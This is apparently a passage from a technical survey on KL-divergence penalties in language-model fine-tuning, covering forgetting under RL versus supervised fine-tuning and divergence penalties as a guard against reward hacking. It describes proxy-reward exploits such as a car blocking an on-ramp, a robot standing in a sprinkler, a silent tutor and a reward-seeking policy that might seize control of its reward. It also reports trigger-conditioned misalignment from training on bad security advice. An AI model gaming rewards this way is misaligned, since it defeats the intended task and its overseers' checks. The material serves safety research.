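Suppose the starting network gives the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The picture shows an even digit. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy $\pi_0$ rescales the probabilities of those answers:

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(S)}\quad\text{for }y\in S,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\log\pi_0(S)$$

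Here the reverse KL is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning with every even digit labeled "0" could reach the same accuracy, but its reverse KL would be −log 0.1, or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward is equivalent to repeating two steps. The first removes the incorrect answers from the current policy and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The second fits the policy to the result by minimizing forward KL. Under suitable conditions, repeating these steps leads to the accurate policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy. Neural networks generally do not meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

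The second step uses the same direction of KL as supervised fine-tuning but differs in whose answers the policy learns from. An experiment on the chemistry task supports this explanation. Training only on correct responses the model had just written preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that learned from stored correct and incorrect responses, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Learning from incorrect answers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving old skills.

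### Whether distance causes forgetting

The strongest causal test used the toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest perfectly accurate policy for each picture and drew the training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This shows that the choice of data matters. It does not prove that KL itself causes forgetting, because changing the labels reduced the distance but also changed what the network learned about each picture.

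They also say they cannot explain why a large KL on the new task should damage old skills. Benchmark scores can fall just because a model starts answering in the wrong format, so they compared the models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The damage therefore seems to go beyond answer format.

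Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report an apparent exception to Shenfeld and colleagues' rule. After training on science questions, their reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old skills than their fine-tuned model did, even though its KL from the starting model was larger. It also kept more of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that had been important before training. But they measured KL on the old tasks, not the new one, and started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. The result is evidence against predicting forgetting from KL on whatever prompts are convenient, but it does not directly test the rule.

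### One peak or two

Reverse KL is usually described as mode-seeking, which suggests that RLHF should cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because a mode-seeking learner may abandon old behaviours. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to show when this happens. The target distribution had an old peak with 75% of the probability, representing existing knowledge, and a new peak with the other 25%, representing a new task.

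In the first experiment, the learner was a single Gaussian that started near the old peak. By the time it had learned the new task well, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL preserved slightly more of the overlap, which matches the usual description.

The results were different for a learner with two Gaussians, one starting near the old peak and the other some distance from the new peak. Reverse KL moved the second Gaussian to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second Gaussian and took probability from the first, and overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but the learner then failed to reach the new peak.

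The direction of KL is probably only one of the causes. The forward-KL learner was trained on samples only from the new peak, much as supervised fine-tuning uses examples only of the new task. Reverse KL can preserve the old peak only if the target includes it, because otherwise the learner would be penalized heavily for staying there. RLHF's target includes old behaviour, since it multiplies the reference policy by a function of the reward. When Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further from the second Gaussian's starting position, the reverse-KL learner began to lose the old peak too.

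### Recent responses matter more than the penalty

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop means the other skills improved slightly.

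| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
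| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, the Llama model's win rate was 41.6% before training. It fell to 11.6% after fine-tuning on general knowledge and to zero after fine-tuning on Countdown, but stayed at 41–42% after reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

Removing the KL penalty that GRPO normally includes made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. GRPO's scoring of each response against others was not essential for limiting forgetting either. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without this scoring, also forgot little, although they often learned less of the new task.

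How recently the model had written the responses mattered more. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on correct responses that the model had written before training, and this caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge this way, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' formula, the method should have worked well, because the starting model's correct answers are samples from the accurate policy closest to that model.

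A likely reason is that the formula assumes the model learns the whole distribution, while the dataset contained at most five responses per prompt. Thinking Machines gave a similar explanation for what happened when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own outputs.

Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when Qwen models wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, and it matched or exceeded its usual accuracy on the new task. Responses therefore do not have to be regenerated at every step, but those written before training were too old. In *CROCO*, by contrast, DPO worked better with stored responses, but *CROCO* compared scores on Danish tasks and did not measure how much the online model forgot.

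### A rule that works better within a task

Chen and colleagues' data only partly support Shenfeld and colleagues' rule. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop for each model and task they checked. But across all these runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of about 0.27.

How much forgetting a given KL indicates depends on the task. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own earlier responses to general-knowledge questions produced a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points elsewhere. Fine-tuning it on the larger model's responses to instruction-following prompts produced a KL of 47.8 but a loss of only 6.2 points. Even within one task, general knowledge, training Llama-3.2-1B on the larger model's responses produced a higher KL but less forgetting than training it on its own earlier responses. KL is therefore more useful for distinguishing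 GRPO from fine-tuning than for ranking two fine-tuned models or setting one safe limit for every task.

Training on another model's responses can also limit the loss of skills if those responses are close enough to what the model being trained would write. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on examples from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT lost skills in many more areas than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training domain, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

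### From chat to agentic tasks

These experiments measure old skills mostly with short questions and new domains with single responses. A developer may also want to know whether honesty, refusal or instruction-following learned in chat will persist when a model uses tools or works through a long task. No known 2026 study answers this while varying only the divergence or the source of the training responses. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a case in which standard RLHF aligned a model in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell whether either choice was responsible.

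*Conditional misalignment* (2026) does isolate the effect of which model wrote the training responses, but it studies how bad conduct spreads, not how good conduct carries over to agentic work. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bad security advice written by either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B, then tested for misaligned responses to other questions, with and without a contextual trigger in the prompt.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own responses limited the spread of misaligned behavior only when the training prompts openly asked for poor advice. With those prompts, the model trained on Qwen's responses gave misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time when the trigger was present, while the model trained on GPT-4.1's responses gave none. When the training prompts were ordinary security questions, the misalignment rate without the trigger was 76.8% after training on GPT-4.1's own responses and 56.3% after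 training on Qwen's. With the trigger, the rates were nearly equal, at 65.9% and 67.8%.

Researchers could run a comparable test of good conduct by training two copies of a model to refuse the same requests, one on refusals the model wrote itself and the other on refusals written by another model, with the same loss and learning rate. Testing both copies in chat and then as agents would show whether the source of the responses affects how well refusal carries over to agentic tasks.

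## Staying close to a trusted model as a safeguard

Developers also use a divergence penalty to keep a model close to its reference for safety. A policy that maximises a wrong reward can score well while doing the intended task badly, which researchers call reward hacking.

1. The reference model behaves acceptably.
2. A policy with a small divergence from the reference behaves much as the reference does.
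3. A penalty on the divergence therefore limits the harm a wrong reward can do.

If the trusted model never does something, a policy with a finite reverse KL from it never does it either. For behaviour that is merely rare in the trusted model, the protection depends on the size of the divergence. If the trusted model does something harmful one time in a million, a policy within a reverse KL of 0.1 can do it up to about 1.2% of the time, and a policy within 10 up to about 76%.

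### Five tasks with a wrong reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested which divergence best protects against reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy gets.

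In the traffic task, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. A car trained on the proxy stops on the on-ramp for good, so the motorway flows freely but the cars behind it never arrive. In a task that sets pandemic lockdown rules, the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In an insulin-dosing task, the proxy favours cheap treatment over the patient's health. A chatbot task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth task is a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

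One kind of penalty compared action probabilities in the states the policy reached, as RLHF does. The other compared state-action distributions, using a discriminator to estimate their ratio, as GAIL does. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five seeds, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
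| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

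Every penalty prevented the collapse. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, though, the action-level penalties did not improve the policy over the reference by more than the variation between seeds. The state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference and true-reward training on glucose, but only 11% on the pandemic task.

These results use the best penalty weight in each case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that choosing that weight requires the true reward, which a developer in this situation does not have.

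### Ordinary actions, extraordinary states

In the glucose task, an action-level penalty can miss a harmful change in policy. Insulin costs money, so the trained policy tends to give slightly less than the reference would. Each dose looks normal, but the shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, which rarely happens under the reference policy. A penalty on state-action distributions detects this because it also depends on glucose levels.

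Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any f-divergence between action distributions and any scaling of it, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised proxy while lowering the true reward. In their construction, the reference policy leaves a good state with a small probability at each step, and the other policy doubles that probability. If the two probabilities are 1% and 2%, the KL divergence at each step is only 0.004, but the chance of having left within 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%.

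The proof depends on averaging the penalty over a task long enough to make the average negligible. The KL in this example sums to about 0.17 over 100 steps, and the sum does not vanish as the task gets longer. RLHF uses a summed penalty like this. However, a sum penalizes every unusual action, even those that barely affect the state. This may be why no weight on the action-level penalties improved on the reference in the glucose task.

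### Why chi-squared punishes rare behaviour harder

Let $w$ be the policy's probability of a state-action pair divided by the reference's. The KL penalty averages $\log w$ over the policy's own behaviour, and the chi-squared penalty, with the reference in the denominator, averages $w-1$ over the same behaviour. A pair that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has a value of 2.3 in the KL average and 9 in the chi-squared average. For a pair that is a million times as likely, the values are 13.8 and almost a million.

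Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. If $r$ is the correlation between them and $g$ is the policy's average proxy reward, then

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

In the proof, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. Switching to another policy can shift this part's average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The coverage coefficient limits a reward model's errors in the same way, and Huang and colleagues' χPO penalises chi-squared divergence for a similar reason.

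With $r=0.6$ and $\chi^2=1$, the average proxy reward cannot exceed 1. A policy that reaches 0.9 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.17 standard deviations in true reward. For a policy that reaches only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.5, so it may be worse than the reference. The bound rules out a loss only for policies that achieve at least 80% of the proxy gain possible at their distance.

Liu and colleagues calculate that the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation is $rg-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. This raises the guaranteed gain at $g=0.9$ from 0.17 to 0.19. The two bounds reach zero at the same $g$, so they guarantee that the same policies are no worse than the reference, but they can rank policies differently.

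Both theorems assume that the policy never goes anywhere the reference never goes. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method did go to such places, because the discriminator received too few updates to estimate the ratio accurately. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits considerably. In two of their environments, the discriminator flagged no such visits, and the researchers could not tell whether there were none or the discriminator had missed them.

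### When the state is a prefix

The advantage of state-action penalties is consistent with the 2019 robotics result, in which Ghasemipour and colleagues credited adversarial imitation's success to matching states. This advantage does not carry over to a language model writing a single response. If the whole response counts as one action, the action-level and state-action penalties are equal for every f-divergence. If each token is an action, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties are still equal, as long as the action-level KL is summed over tokens rather than averaged. As in distillation, they are equal because each prefix records every action that led to it.

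In the chatbot task, chi-squared's main advantage over KL was reliability. GPT-4o mini compared the tuned models' responses with the reference's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. Four of the KL runs did about as well, but the fifth hacked the reward and won only 12%. The medians were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of how often reward hacking occurs.

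Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once developers train language models over several turns or with tools. Their proof that the penalties are equal assumes that the environment responds predictably, and users and search engines do not. But if the state is the full transcript, the penalties remain equal even when responses are unpredictable, because both policies face the same user and the probabilities of the user's replies cancel in the ratio. The penalties differ when the state that matters is outside the transcript. For an agent that edits files, many different transcripts can leave the files in the same condition, and a state-level penalty could depend on how likely the reference policy was to leave them that way.

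### When the hack is nearer than the improvement

A penalty on divergence from a reference policy can select the intended behaviour only if a reward-hacking policy diverges enough from the reference. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the intended policy 14 and the hacking policy 20. If the intended policy's divergence from the reference is 2, the penalty weight must be below 2, or the reference will rank above it. If the hacking policy's divergence is 10, any weight above 0.75 ranks it below the intended policy, so a weight of 1 works. If its divergence is only 3, no weight works, because the weight would have to be both above 6 and below 2.

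Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists. In four gridworlds, they trained one policy on the true reward, one on the faulty reward, and a reference policy in a version of the task that could not be hacked. They used two methods to make each policy random, favouring actions in proportion to their estimated value (soft) and taking a random action 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of ten seeds in which some weight ranked the intended policy above the other two.

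| Policies and state-action penalty | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases. None existed in any of the rocks and diamonds cases, where a switch makes worthless rocks give more reward than diamonds.

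The test compares three finished policies and does not train a policy with the penalty. Such training might produce a fourth policy that improves a little without hacking. The test's reference policy had learned in a different version of the task. In Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier tomato-watering gridworld experiment, the reference was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added to leave room for improvement, so the intended policy was close to the reference. The results suggest that the safeguard works best when the reference is already nearly good enough.

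Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. When the learner has an experience with a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience, scores both policies with its current reward estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. This performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, although freezing the reward model after initial training did so in five. The method needs initial data without hacking, and it cannot reject a hack that its reward estimates already score highly.

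### Rewards with extreme errors

The third step of the argument can fail even when the divergence is almost zero. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small reverse KL.

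That policy increases the probability of a few responses with very high scores. Suppose a response from the reference scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light tail). Each row below shows a policy whose average reward is at least about 10 higher than the reference's.

| Score $t$ | Responses scoring above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
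| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the extreme scores are errors, the true quality of the responses barely changes, because nearly all of them are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the formula for RLHF's tilted target, the normalising sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no best policy exists.

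Chi-squared divergence prevents this if the reward's variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed column, the chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million, so the trick requires a larger divergence as the scores get more extreme. With an even heavier tail, $t^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite and the divergences fall from about 3.1 to 0.1, so chi-squared doesn't prevent the trick either.

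Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would be a very poor exploit, because it would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

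Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, because the proof that a weakly penalised policy achieves high true quality also assumes that the reward's errors are independent of quality. If the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, those responses will get the highest scores, and selecting for high scores will not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why quality fell in earlier experiments as optimisation continued. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite errors in its rewards.

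Bounding the reward removes heavy tails but can introduce another error. For example, if a stock-trading agent's rewards are clipped, every loss past the limit gets the same penalty, so the agent has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### A reference that only imitates people

The first step takes the reference model's behaviour for granted. A pretrained model imitates human text. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether staying close to an imitation also means staying close to the people it imitates.

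Keeping a tuned model close to a trusted imitator need not keep it close to the people being imitated. Suppose the imitator does something 1% of the time that people never do, but otherwise matches them. The forward KL used to train the imitator is then about 0.01. A tuned model that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite reverse KL from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

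The main theorem shows how a reward-seeking policy could exploit this. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour. A program $n$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The theorem then supposes that an unprecedented event occurs.

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrators well so far.
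2. Write a variant that behaves identically until the new event and then pursues the reward almost optimally. Let $\Delta$ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a search procedure.
3. The event has never occurred, so the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data has favoured one over the other, and the variant still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
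4. Adding up over all programs, the imitator gives reward-seeking a share of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches to it completely has a KL of at most about $\Delta\log 2$ from the imitator.

This KL is added only once, however long the policy pursues the reward. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the KL would be 69 nats, which is how far DPO moved Pythia-2.8B from its reference in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, so a realistic $\Delta$ would probably be larger.

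More demonstrations help very little. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, because the only actions that become more likely are the reward-maximising ones, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

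No real language model reasons over all programs, and the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. The result matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. In a simulated conversation, the untuned model generated the student's lines and a tuned policy generated the teacher's. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The policy's total KL divergence from the untuned model was capped at either 10 or 20 over an episode of 256 tokens.

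The tuned teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untuned teacher to the tuned one in 85% of comparisons at the smaller KL limit and 89% at the larger. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns, after which further silence added almost none. The teacher model in Fu and colleagues' distillation experiments had the same weakness with repetitive text.

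A KL of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from the reference model that imitates them. When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit on total KL, silent turns were at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. They recommend that developers watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

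The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator into a simple, nonhuman pattern while diverging little from it. It does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general. The researchers did only seven runs and discarded one because it earned too little reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This reference keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

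If one plausible model gives "blue", "grey" and "black" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the imitator uses the lower probability for each word (0.5, 0.1 and 0.1) and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, and it gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second.

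Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients and began with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The method requires too much computation for a language model, and nobody has found a practical approximation. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of plausible demonstrators, but the protection fails if every model in the ensemble wrongly allows the same action. Cohen and colleagues therefore hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.
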